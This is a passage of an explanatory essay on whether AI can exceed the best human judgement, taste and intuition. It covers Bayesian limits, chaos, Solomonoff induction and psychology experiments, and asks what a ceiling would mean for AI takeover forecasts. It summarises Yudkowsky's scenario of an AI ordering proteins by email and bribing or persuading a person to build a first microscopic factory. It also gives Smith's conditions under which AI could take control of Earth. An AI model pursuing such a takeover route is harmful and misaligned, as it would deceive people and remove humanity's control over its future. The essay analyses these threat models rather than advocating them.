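# Can AI exceed the best human judgement, taste and intuition, and what follows for forecasts of AI takeover?

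## What is the claim, and who has made it?

The ceiling hypothesis is the claim that the best human thinkers are already near the maximum possible at judgement, taste and intuition, so artificial intelligence (AI) can be only slightly better at them. Judgement here means choosing well when the evidence is incomplete and no procedure gives the answer, as when a diplomat decides whether a rival is bluffing. Taste is the ability to tell better from worse before any test settles it. Intuition is the ability to recognise a pattern quickly, from experience, without being able to fully explain how. The hypothesis does not apply to mathematics, programming or memory, where AI may far surpass any human.

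The economist and blogger Noah Smith put the idea most plainly in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), an essay that Asia Times republished. Smith suggested that people specialise in a few kinds of thinking: they extract patterns from sparse data, turn those patterns into intuition and judgement, and pass them on in language. In these narrow areas, Smith wrote, "we've basically approached the theoretical maximum". Smith's example is Terence Tao, widely considered the best living mathematician. Talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but on where to get lunch or which films are best "he'll just sound like a fairly smart normal dude". Smith expected that AI would surpass Tao at mathematics but might never get much better than the most thoughtful people at choosing lunch.

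The lunch example is weaker than it looks. It shows that mathematical talent does not make someone good at recommending restaurants, but it does not show a limit on how good a recommendation could be. Someone who knew every restaurant in the city and every meal you had ever enjoyed might do much better than either Tao or a clever friend.

Smith had two further reasons. The first is that natural selection would have pushed people towards the kind of thinking that worked best for a small brain, and engineers would have first automated what people do worst. The second is that AI had improved greatly at mathematics, coding and forecasting over the previous year, while the ordinary chatbot did not seem much more intelligent. A ceiling would explain that, but so would the way developers train these systems. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster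 Dwarkesh Patel at length. Patel argues that AI passes the best humans within a few years wherever a computer can check the answers and the system can practise thousands of times. Nobody can check a lunch recommendation that way. On his account, AI's taste has improved slowly because it has had too little practice with clear results, and progress could speed up if somebody found a way to provide that practice.

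Smith gave the idea only a "nonzero chance" and presented it as a sidetrack from his essay's main point. When he quoted the passage again in July 2026, he described it as a year old, but it was closer to five months old. The essay, *Superintelligence is already here, today*, draws on an Atlantic interview with Tao, apparently the one that *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* dates to 24 February 2026. A preview of the essay was online by 5 March.

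### Language models, and why takeover forecasts lean on strategy

Most of the systems in this debate are language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers start with random numbers in the function and run it on an enormous body of human writing. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the words that actually came next. This training produces fluent text and a great deal of knowledge, which surprised many specialists, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told Quanta Magazine, "I never would've dreamed it."

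In a second stage, developers reward the model for answers that people rate highly or that a computer can verify, such as a program that passes its tests. They then build agents, which are programs that run a model repeatedly until a task is complete. Because the model learns from human writing in the first stage, there is some reason to expect its judgement to be human-like. The second stage can make it better than the people it learned from, most easily where the reward is reliable.

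AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. Forecasts of it usually begin with takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view, common among people who work on AI safety, that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The ceiling hypothesis contradicts the claim that this advantage will extend to virtually every task.

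Forecasters rely on superior strategy because an AI system starts from a weak position. It runs on machines that people own and can switch off, and it needs people to mine the minerals and make the chips. In these accounts, the AI usually overcomes this weakness by planning better than people do. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith quotes a 2022 scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A system emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix the proteins into a first microscopic factory. A ceiling on judgement need not limit the system's ability to design the proteins, which is science. But it would limit how well the system could know whom to approach, what to tell them and what the authorities will overlook, because these require judgement about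 people based on thin evidence.

In the essay with the lunch example, which Asia Times republished, Smith nevertheless bet that AI "could defeat humans and take control of Earth today" if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the chain that produces AI. He pointed out that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart, yet neither advantage stopped humans from conquering the planet. So an AI that only equalled people in judgement could still defeat them through its other advantages.

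Smith's other writing from those months also suggests that he doubted the ceiling. On 13 February, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, he wrote that the remaining human advantages would probably not last. Shortly afterwards he added that it had "always seemed impossible" to him that humanity had reached the pinnacle of intelligence. He thought a robot uprising was worth worrying about but not immediate, and he feared engineered viruses more. In an interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%, mainly because people could order obedient agents to do something terrible. The figure is soft, since Smith had pressed several AI models until their estimates rose from 1.5% to 10%. He accepted that a superintelligent "machine god" could be vastly superhuman, but kept roughly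 to his older estimates of the risk from one, 0.1% for extinction and perhaps 1% for collapse. Those estimates were low because he thought it would have little reason to kill anyone, not because he thought its judgement would be limited.

### Four steps, and what would count against each

To get from Smith's remark to a lower chance of takeover takes an argument in four steps.

1. Human judgement is the extraction of patterns from sparse data, meaning few or noisy observations relative to what must be inferred.
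2. There is a bound on what anyone can extract from such data.
3. The best humans are near that bound.
4. AI can therefore gain little over them in judgement, which weakens the route to takeover that runs through better strategy.

The first step would fail if good judgement depends largely on things computers have in abundance. Perhaps an experienced doctor judges well mainly because she remembers thousands of patients, and would judge even better if she remembered a million and never got tired. Evidence for this would be an AI system whose judgement kept improving as its developers gave it more memory or more time to compare options, without making it any better at finding patterns.

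The second step, in its simplest form, is hard to deny. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time and nothing else about it is predictable, nobody can call it correctly more than 73% of the time in the long run. The rest is irreducible error, which no predictor can remove with the information available. An opponent should focus on that last condition, because more information can raise the limit on accuracy. A blood test raises it for a diagnosis, and a machine that can read every relevant document has a higher limit than a person who can read fifty. Evidence that judgements keep improving as the judge takes in more material would not refute the limit, but would make it much less of a constraint on AI.

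The argument depends most on its third step, which is supported mainly by Smith's evolutionary argument. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives a version of the same reasoning, in which evolution optimised people for certain skills and clumsy human designs struggle to outdo it. The essay also acknowledges that the scale of computing power and data behind a single model may make up for crude methods. Evolution also optimised people for life in small bands of foragers, not for deciding which drug trial to fund.

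Chess is the obvious counterexample. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* recounts that programmers had long known how to apply brute force to the game, and that their programs came to beat people easily once neural networks added some "squishy judgement" about positions. So even a grandmaster's feel for the game could be surpassed. A defender of the ceiling can fairly reply that chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and that a program can generate plenty of data by playing itself millions of times. To refute the third step, a machine or a statistical formula would have to clearly beat the best people, using the same information, where examples are few.

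The fourth step could fail even if the other three held. A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot when decisions repeat, just as a casino profits from an edge of a few percent on each bet. Contests in which slightly better judges took nearly all the winnings would be evidence against the fourth step. So would contests in which both sides had equal judgement and one won through speed, numbers or technical skill, as Smith supposes would happen in a struggle for the planet.

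### "Not yet" and "never much better"

People who discuss the limits of AI often confuse the claim that AI does not yet match good human judgement with the claim that it can never be much better than good human judgement. A model that picks dull research projects in 2026 is evidence for the first claim but almost none for the second, because a weak system falls short of the human level wherever the ceiling is. The first claim is only a reason to forecast AI takeover later, whereas the second is a reason to think it less likely at any date.

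The choice of humans matters as much. Smith compares AI with "the most thoughtful, eloquent humans", so an AI that beats the average person, or even the average professional, would not refute his claim. If average judgement is poor and the best is nearly perfect, AI could still change the world a good deal by giving everyone the advice that only a few can now get, without ever exceeding the best human judgement.

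### Relatives of the claim

Several other writers have defended similar claims, but they disagree about who is near the limit and on which tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in March 2026 that intelligence has an optimum, which smart individuals come close to but don't quite reach. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think trained people, especially in teams, are near the limit in forecasting events such as elections, whereas Smith had counted forecasting among the things AI was getting much better at. The investor Clifford Sosin thinks the obstacle lies outside the mind. He argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but produces no new facts, and that most of what matters depends on complex systems that reasoning alone cannot predict. Smith has since complicated his own claim by adding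 that AI may exploit "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp.

Naam (2026) makes a separate objection to fast takeoff that is easy to confuse with these. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each further advance requires more computing power and money. That could be true even if judgement has no ceiling, and it concerns how fast AI improves more than where it stops. Against the idea of a ceiling, *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls it "fundamentally anthropocentric" to count on a plateau near the human level. That seems fair as a starting presumption, since it would be quite a coincidence if the best possible judgement were human, but it doesn't answer someone who has a specific reason to expect a plateau.

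The argument is older than today's language models. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued against the idea that AI could design ever better AI in a runaway process. He claimed that general intelligence does not exist, since an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

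Part of Yudkowsky's reply directly addresses the third step. He noted that natural selection never built an animal with steel bones or wheels, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars, so the lack of a better evolved mind does not show that a better mind is impossible. Another of his examples is less relevant to that step. Somebody in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how temperature depends on pressure. That person lacked knowledge of physics, but judgement could have a ceiling however much physics anyone learns.

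On the theorem, Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and that ours is not one of them. He made the point with coins. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple recipe for predicting a coin of unknown bias: after *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at five in six. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate reaches about three quarters within a dozen flips and is close to 73% after a couple of hundred. Someone who knew the bias from the start would predict the early flips better, but later flips only slightly better.

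If the sequence instead repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads and never improves, while a person notices the cycle and soon predicts almost every flip. Yudkowsky ranked Solomonoff induction above the person. It is an ideal method that considers every computer program that could have generated the data and favours the shortest. No real computer can carry it out, but it would find any pattern that a short program could produce, including those that people miss.

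Yudkowsky's example shows, as he intended, that there is room above human intelligence. It also shows where extra intelligence is nearly useless, because on the plain biased coin the ideal method ends up no better than Laplace's rule. Whether the ceiling hypothesis holds depends on how many of the questions that call for judgement are like the biased coin, and how many contain a cycle that nobody has noticed.

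## Is there a limit to what anyone can learn from little data?

There is a limit, and in simple cases anyone can calculate it. The calculation starts from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives:

$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

*H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. *P(H)* is the prior, the probability someone assigns to the hypothesis before seeing the data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Suppose one restaurant in ten is excellent, and 60% of diners rave about an excellent restaurant while 20% rave about any other. One rave raises the probability that a restaurant is excellent from 10% to 25%. A second raises it to 50% and a third to 75%.

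Now suppose the judge knows that half the restaurants on this street are excellent. She starts at 50%, so a single rave review takes her to 75%. Knowing this about the street raises her estimate as much as two rave reviews would.

### The least possible error

To get an exact limit, let quality vary from restaurant to restaurant along a bell curve with a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Each review equals the restaurant's true quality plus a random error with a variance of 3, because diners have moods and odd tastes. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Conjugate priors*, a set of notes for statistics students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), give the formula for the uncertainty that remains after *n* reviews:

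$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{post}}}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}}+\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

With three reviews the right-hand side is 1/1 + 3/3 = 2, so the remaining variance is 0.5. The best estimate is halfway between the average restaurant and the average of the three reviews. Its expected squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for either ignoring the reviews or taking their average at face value.

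Nobody with only this information can do better than 0.5 on average, although anyone can get lucky once. A lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare proves this for every possible way of turning observations into an estimate. The reason is easy to see from one identity, in which *θ* is the true quality, *x* the reviews and *g* any guess:

$$E\big[(\theta-g)^2\mid x\big]=\operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid x)+\big(g-E[\theta\mid x]\big)^2$$

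The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which is the same whatever the guess. The second term is the penalty for guessing anything other than the posterior mean. A perfect reasoner reduces this penalty to zero, leaving only the irreducible error.

Every judge faces a limit, but it depends on what she already knows. Suppose a second judge knows the chef's record, the rent and the suppliers, and this cuts her prior variance from 1 to 0.4. The same three reviews would leave her with a variance of 1/(2.5 + 1), or about 0.29. The first judge would need seven or eight reviews to match that. If the second judge also knew each reviewer's habits well enough to cut the noise variance of a review from 3 to 1, her limit would fall to 0.18.

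The improvement also leads to better choices. If each judge picks the most promising of ten restaurants, the first judge's pick will on average be 1.09 standard deviations better than an ordinary restaurant, and the second judge's, with her limit of 0.29, will be 1.30 better. Someone who knew the true quality of all ten would get 1.54. Without any extra reviews, background knowledge therefore closes almost half of the gap between the first judge's pick and the best possible one.

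This shows that the ceiling hypothesis is ambiguous about which data are sparse. If the "sparse data" are the three reviews, then an AI system that has read every review ever written can beat the best human judge without being any better at reasoning. If the data include everything the judge has ever learned, they are not sparse, and the limit constrains the AI much less than it constrains a person who has eaten in a few hundred restaurants. A defender of the hypothesis can say that the AI has more knowledge, not better judgement. That is a fair distinction in psychology, but someone negotiating against the AI is at the same disadvantage either way.

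### Chance events, and what more thought can add

The same identity applies to forecasts of events. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When an event has probability *p*, a forecaster who announces *q* has an expected score of

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the lowest anyone can expect for an event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). For an event with a 70% chance, that is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22. So good forecasters may have nearly equal scores, and a perfect reasoner may score only slightly better.

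But the 70% depends on what the forecasters know. Suppose one of them finds a document that splits these events into two equally common kinds, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. The limit for that forecaster falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. The others were making the best possible use of what they knew, but the better-informed forecaster could still beat them by a wide margin.

The data processing inequality is a general theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. For example, a summary based only on reviews of a restaurant cannot contain more information about the restaurant than the reviews do, however clever the summariser is and however long the work takes. If the summariser also draws on a memory of eating there, that memory counts as further data.

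The theorem limits both machines and people, but people face a tighter limit because they lose information as they read. A person skims, forgets and reduces a long file to an impression, so their judgement can use only what they retained, while the theoretical limit depends on the whole file. There may be no difference between the two limits for three short reviews, but the difference could be large for ten thousand pages of company accounts.

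### Chaos

Some systems are hard to predict even with plenty of data. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes, because small differences grow exponentially. Smith, on Noahpinion, gives this as a reason why intelligence might reach a limit, because the resources needed to extract more information could grow explosively even with endless data.

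If errors double every *τ* days, a forecast that starts with an error *δ* stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size *Δ*. The prediction horizon *T* is therefore

$$T=\tau\,\log_2\!\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

The logarithm makes precision a poor investment. Take a system in which errors double every two days:

| Starting error, as a share of the tolerable error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
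| One tenth | 7 days |
| One thousandth | 20 days |
| One millionth | 40 days |
| One billionth | 60 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by another 20 days. Even the most intelligent forecaster could not predict a year ahead, because that would require a starting error about 10<sup>55</sup> times smaller than the tolerable error, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms.

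In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala responds to the argument that such limits leave even a superhuman mind with little advantage. He accepts that noise accumulates, that forecasters can observe only a small part of a system like the weather, and that something similar probably applies to human societies. But he points out that limits to prediction do not imply that people are close to them. He concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence.

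The table supports him. A forecaster who improves from one tenth to one ten-thousandth gains only 20 days, but that quadruples the horizon, from about 7 days to 27. That would be an enormous advantage in a war or a financial panic. Weather is the standard example of chaos, yet computer models forecast it several days further ahead than anyone can by looking at the sky.

A planner doesn't always need a long forecast, either. A sailor can cross an ocean without predicting the gusts of the third week, because she can check conditions each morning and adjust. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that an AI system could work out a ten-year chain of events in advance, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could do well by observing often and correcting quickly.

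### The ideal learner

The second restaurant judge did better because she had a better prior. How well could a learner do with no special knowledge of restaurants, weather or anything else? The usual theoretical answer is Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that Yudkowsky ranked above human intelligence in his reply to Chollet.

The method gives every program that could print the observations a prior weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is its length in bits, so a program that is 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. The method discards each program whose output contradicts an observation, and predicts the next observation by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. For the coin that repeats heads, tails, tails, a program that lists the flips one by one must get longer with every flip, while a program that prints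 the cycle stays short, so after a few dozen flips the short program has nearly all the weight.

Real computers cannot carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general test can identify them. It is therefore a standard to compare real learners with, much as engineers compare real engines with a frictionless one.

With sparse data, this standard is a less definite ceiling than it looks. Suppose the observations are yes-or-no events, and the shortest full description of the process behind them takes *K* bits. A standard theorem shows that the squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones, added up over an endless sequence, come to at most about 0.35*K*. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that limit is about 350. No single squared difference can exceed 1, so the method could be badly wrong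 for the first 350 observations and still stay within the limit, which means the theorem guarantees nothing useful for someone with only three restaurant reviews.

The method would usually do much better than that, but how much better depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for gravity, gravity is a short hypothesis and the method finds it quickly. In another language, describing gravity might take thousands of bits. The choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate, but judgement is mostly about cases where data are scarce. So even for the ideal learner, the ceiling on judgement from sparse data depends on the language it starts with.

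The no-free-lunch theorems explain why every learner needs a prior, meaning some initial assumptions about what is likely. Four coin flips can produce 16 possible sequences. If all 16 are equally likely, then after three heads the fourth flip is as likely to be heads as tails, and the same is true after any other three flips. Any rule for predicting the fourth flip will therefore be right in exactly half of the 16 cases. Experience helps only if some sequences are more likely than others, and a learner does well when its prior favours those sequences.

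But our world has patterns, as Yudkowsky told Chollet. The theorems therefore allow for a learner that is much better than people at nearly every problem that comes up in our world, and they are no evidence that people are close to the best possible learners here.

### Chollet's ball

Chollet's argument for a ceiling depends on how he defines intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) called for a definition that allows fair comparisons between AI systems, and between AI systems and people. The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, summarises Chollet's definition as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. That is close to sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

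In his posts of March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He wrote that raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower, as people imagine. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work hardly matters. He accepted that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of these too by using external tools.

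The first part of this argument is sound. If intelligence is the amount of useful knowledge a learner gets from a given amount of experience, there must be a limit to how much any learner can get. In the restaurant example, a judge reaches that limit when she combines her prior and the reviews correctly. After that, she can improve her judgement only by getting better information.

It does not follow that people are near the maximum. A steam engine also has a conversion ratio with a strict upper limit, set by the laws of thermodynamics. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen's engine turned about 1% or less of the heat from its coal into useful work, and the best gas-fired power stations now exceed 60%. The limit existed all along, and for most of that time engines were nowhere near it. To support a ceiling on human judgement, Chollet would need a measurement of how round the human ball already is. (The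 next section takes up attempts to make one.)

The evidence Towell offers on Chollet's behalf does not settle this either. People score about 85% on the puzzles Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples, and Towell notes that AI systems scored much lower at the time. That showed that people were ahead of those systems, but people could still be far from the limit of what can be learned from a few examples.

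Small improvements can also matter more than the image of the ball suggests. A football and a ball bearing both look round, but only the bearing is round enough to use in a jet engine. Whether the last few percent of improvement is worth having depends on the use.

### Seven things at a time

Towell agrees with Chollet that sample efficiency has an optimum and that people are close to it. His main objection is that they are close only for a certain class of problems. In his account, people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, which forces them to compress what they see into simple, general ideas. This worked well for the problems their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or making a tool in a few steps, but it works badly for problems with hundreds of interacting variables.

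Towell claims that the no-free-lunch theorem "guarantees" such weaknesses, but that is too strong, because every weakness the theorem requires could occur in worlds without patterns. His claim about problems with many variables needs separate evidence. He offers AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as an example of a machine finding structure that people could not hold in their heads.

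He also disputes Chollet's point about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. He is partly right. There are about 1.5 million billion ways to choose seven variables from 500, so examining one group every second would take 47 million years. Even that search would miss some patterns. If an alarm rings whenever an even number of ten switches is on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off, then looking at any nine of them doesn't help predict whether it will ring.

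Still, a person with a pencil can count ten switches, and with enough paper and an enormous amount of time could carry out every calculation in AlphaFold by hand. So tools do remove the memory limit in principle, as Chollet says. But they don't give their user a quick feel for the pattern, which may be all that matters when a decision is due within hours.

Teams are another kind of external tool, but Smith doubts on Noahpinion that they close the gap. A team can use a pattern only if some member can notice it and explain it to the others. A very diffuse pattern may be too hard both to notice and to explain, whereas a computer can work with the whole pattern.

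Towell's account of hunches complicates his case. He distinguishes conscious thought, which holds seven items, from an older, largely unconscious system that recognises patterns with no sharp limit on their complexity. When the older system finds something too complicated to put into words, the person experiences it as a feeling, as when a mechanic senses that an engine is about to fail. Towell takes this as proof that people miss things, since they cannot turn the feeling into a theory.

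But this feeling is what "intuition" means in the ceiling hypothesis. If unconscious recognition escapes the limit of seven items, that limit gives us little reason to expect machines to have much better intuition, and more reason to expect them to be better at explaining, checking and combining what they recognise. Towell's argument applies fully when good judgement means deliberately weighing forty considerations, but it may support Chollet's position when good judgement means walking into a room and sensing that something is wrong.

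### The falling apple

Yudkowsky had argued against a nearby ceiling long before these exchanges, in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when it has delivered 4,194,304 bits, or roughly half a megabyte. Scientists work out that the message is a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years, and from a handful of them the scientists infer the physics of the senders' five-dimensional world. The aliens, who think far more slowly, never suspect how much the humans have learned.

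Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what he saw. He wrote that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He did not deny that there is a limit. Each further bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits can at best single out one possibility in a million. But he objected that people hear the word "bounded" and assume the bound must be close to what they are used to. He gave the example of a supernova, whose power is bounded but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

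The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that the frames do not contain the necessary information. Two apples side by side attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On camera they show no sign of moving toward each other as they fall, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall by gravity, the reasoner must suppose that an object off-screen is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. It is simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

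More frames would not help much, because once twenty of them have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Learning more about gravity took deliberate observations of things that a video of a falling apple would not show. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects in the eighteenth century with an apparatus that included a ball weighing about 160 kilograms and a cage to keep out draughts. Physicists tested general relativity against a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

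Titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner that confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Part of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. He said only that the reasoner would be considering relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, while titotal attacked the claim that it would think relativity fairly likely. The weaker claim is almost trivial, because Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before it sees the first frame. The stronger claim seems to be wrong, as titotal argues, because millions of bits of video are of little use if almost none of them depend on which theory of gravity is true.

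That refutes the apple example, but not Yudkowsky's broader point that a limit can exist and still be far above us. Titotal himself said that no real AI system would have so little information, and today's language models have been trained on physics textbooks. The scientists in the story also had far more to go on than three frames, including all of human mathematics and decades to think.

### The cost of getting there

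A second critique, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain, argues that even if the frames did contain enough information, no superintelligence could extract it starting from scratch. It distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from given data and what a real system can work out. If a woman says that she has three siblings, the first a brother and the second a sister, no amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third, because the information is missing. In other cases, the data contain all the information needed, but working out the answer is the obstacle.

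The critic's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A map contains all the information needed to solve it. But with 30 cities there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to check them all.

The example also shows how much a better method can reduce the computation needed. Programs that avoid checking every route have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities, and tours within a few percent of the shortest for millions. The worst cases remain out of reach, as far as anyone knows, but ordinary ones are much easier than one would expect from the number of routes. A problem that takes too much computation with one method may take little with another, so computational limits, like informational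 limits, do not put the ceiling at the human level.

The critic's larger argument is that a learner can manage with little data only by reusing knowledge it has already learned or that was built in, and that this knowledge originally took abundant data to acquire. Children learn language from relatively little speech partly because evolution prepared them to over many generations. An AI system starts with much less built in, so it has to read an enormous amount instead.

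The critic concludes that training an AI system must be slow and wasteful, but firmly expects superintelligence to be possible. In the critic's view, the number of useful patterns a system can store and apply matters more than how quickly it learned them. This counts against stories in which a new AI deduces everything from very little data. It counts at least as much against the ceiling hypothesis, because a machine's memory can grow and developers can copy what one system has learned into a million others, while each human judge has to start learning from childhood.

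## How near are the best human judges to the limit of what data allow?

For a few simple judgements, psychologists have measured how close people come to the limit of what the data allow. They work out what a perfect reasoner would answer from the same information, then compare people's answers with it.

### Guessing from one number

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked two groups of students, of 208 and 142, to predict a total from a single number. If a film has taken $10 million so far, how much will it take altogether? If a cake has been in the oven for 35 minutes, how long does it need in total? Each student made one guess about each of five quantities.

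Let *t* be the amount so far and *T* the total. If someone is equally likely to hear about the film at any point in its run, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(T\mid t)\propto \frac{p(T)}{T}\qquad\text{for } T\ge t$$

The prior *p(T)* describes how totals vary, and the psychologists took it from records of 5,302 films. Most films earn little and a few earn a great deal. The distribution is close to a power law, with *p(T)* proportional to *T*<sup>−*γ*</sup>. The probability that the total exceeds some value *x* is then (*t*/*x*)<sup>*γ*</sup>. The best guess is the value of *x* that makes this probability one half, which is 2<sup>1/*γ*</sup> times *t*, or about 1.5*t* for films. A film that has taken $40 million will probably take about $60 million in total.

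Life spans need a different rule because they follow a bell curve, with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The best guess for the age at death of a man who is now 18 or 39 is about 75, and for a man of 96 it is only slightly more than 96. The film rule would give an age at death of 15 for a girl of 10 and 112 for a man of 75.

The students' median guesses followed the right rule for each quantity. For life spans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives, the medians were indistinguishable from the perfect reasoner's answers. The students did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. Another group put a typical reign at 30 years, but the records imply about 16. For a pharaoh who had already ruled for 11 years, a perfect reasoner with the right prior would guess 17 or 18 years in total, and one with the students'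 prior would guess 23. The students' guesses closely fit the second prior, so they seem to have reasoned well from a false belief about how long pharaohs reigned.

This is good evidence for the ceiling hypothesis, at least for questions of this kind. It also fits Smith's remark about Tao and lunch, since mathematical genius would hardly help anyone guess a film's takings from one number. But the result is a median across a crowd, so it doesn't directly test the ceiling hypothesis, which is about individuals.

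Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply that reused the original paper's title, simulated people who each remembered only two cases. Each simulated person ignored any case smaller than the number in the question and answered with the smaller of those left. Someone who remembered relatives dying at 70 and 89 would predict that a man of 75 will live to 89. If neither case was large enough, the person added 30% to the number in the question. For six of the eight quantities, the medians of these simulated crowds were closer to the students' medians than the Bayesian predictions were. The model's worst error was to predict that a man of 96 would live to about 125, and adding less than 30% fixed it.

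Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) then tested individuals in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, asking 35 people to make 20 predictions about each of eight quantities. Each new question used a number drawn at random between zero and the person's previous answer. Someone who remembers only two fixed cases would soon give the same answer every time, while someone who knows the whole distribution would keep giving answers that vary as the real quantities do. People's answers mostly varied as the real quantities do. Across the six quantities with usable records, the Bayesian model's average deviation from people's answers was little more than a third of the two-case model's, although the two-case model fit slightly better for poems and life spans.

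So individuals know more than two cases. But Lewandowsky and colleagues also concluded that people do not give their best guess. They seem to answer with a random draw from the range of totals they consider possible, giving likelier totals more often. On average, drawing at random adds as much squared error as the best possible guesser would have in total. Someone who guesses a young man's life span this way will typically miss by about 23 years, compared with 16 for the best possible guesser. A person with only two remembered cases would also miss by about 23. Under either explanation, individuals have about twice the minimum squared error even on an easy question, and the crowd does much better.

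### One example of a letter

A second test is closer to what people usually mean by learning from sparse data. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another example of it among 20 characters. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people recruited online were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the best neural network in the comparison and 13.5% for a more standard one.

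The researchers' own program had an error rate of 3.3%. It treats a character as a series of pen strokes and searches for the strokes that best explain the image, using what it has learned from other alphabets about how people write. When the researchers retrained the program and the standard network on five alphabets instead of 30, the program's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the network's rose to more than 22%.

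People have an error rate of only 4.5%, so they have little room to improve. The program's slight lead may be due to chance. But the task suits people unusually well, because people invented these characters to be easy to write by hand and tell apart. A learner with human habits therefore starts with nearly the right prior. People don't have this advantage when they judge the stock market or a foreign government's intentions, which nobody designed to be easy for us to understand.

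### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts and simple formulas on judgements the experts made for a living, such as whether a prisoner would stay out of trouble on parole. Both used the same facts, which the experts thought over and the formulas added up with fixed weights. The experts almost never did better than the formulas.

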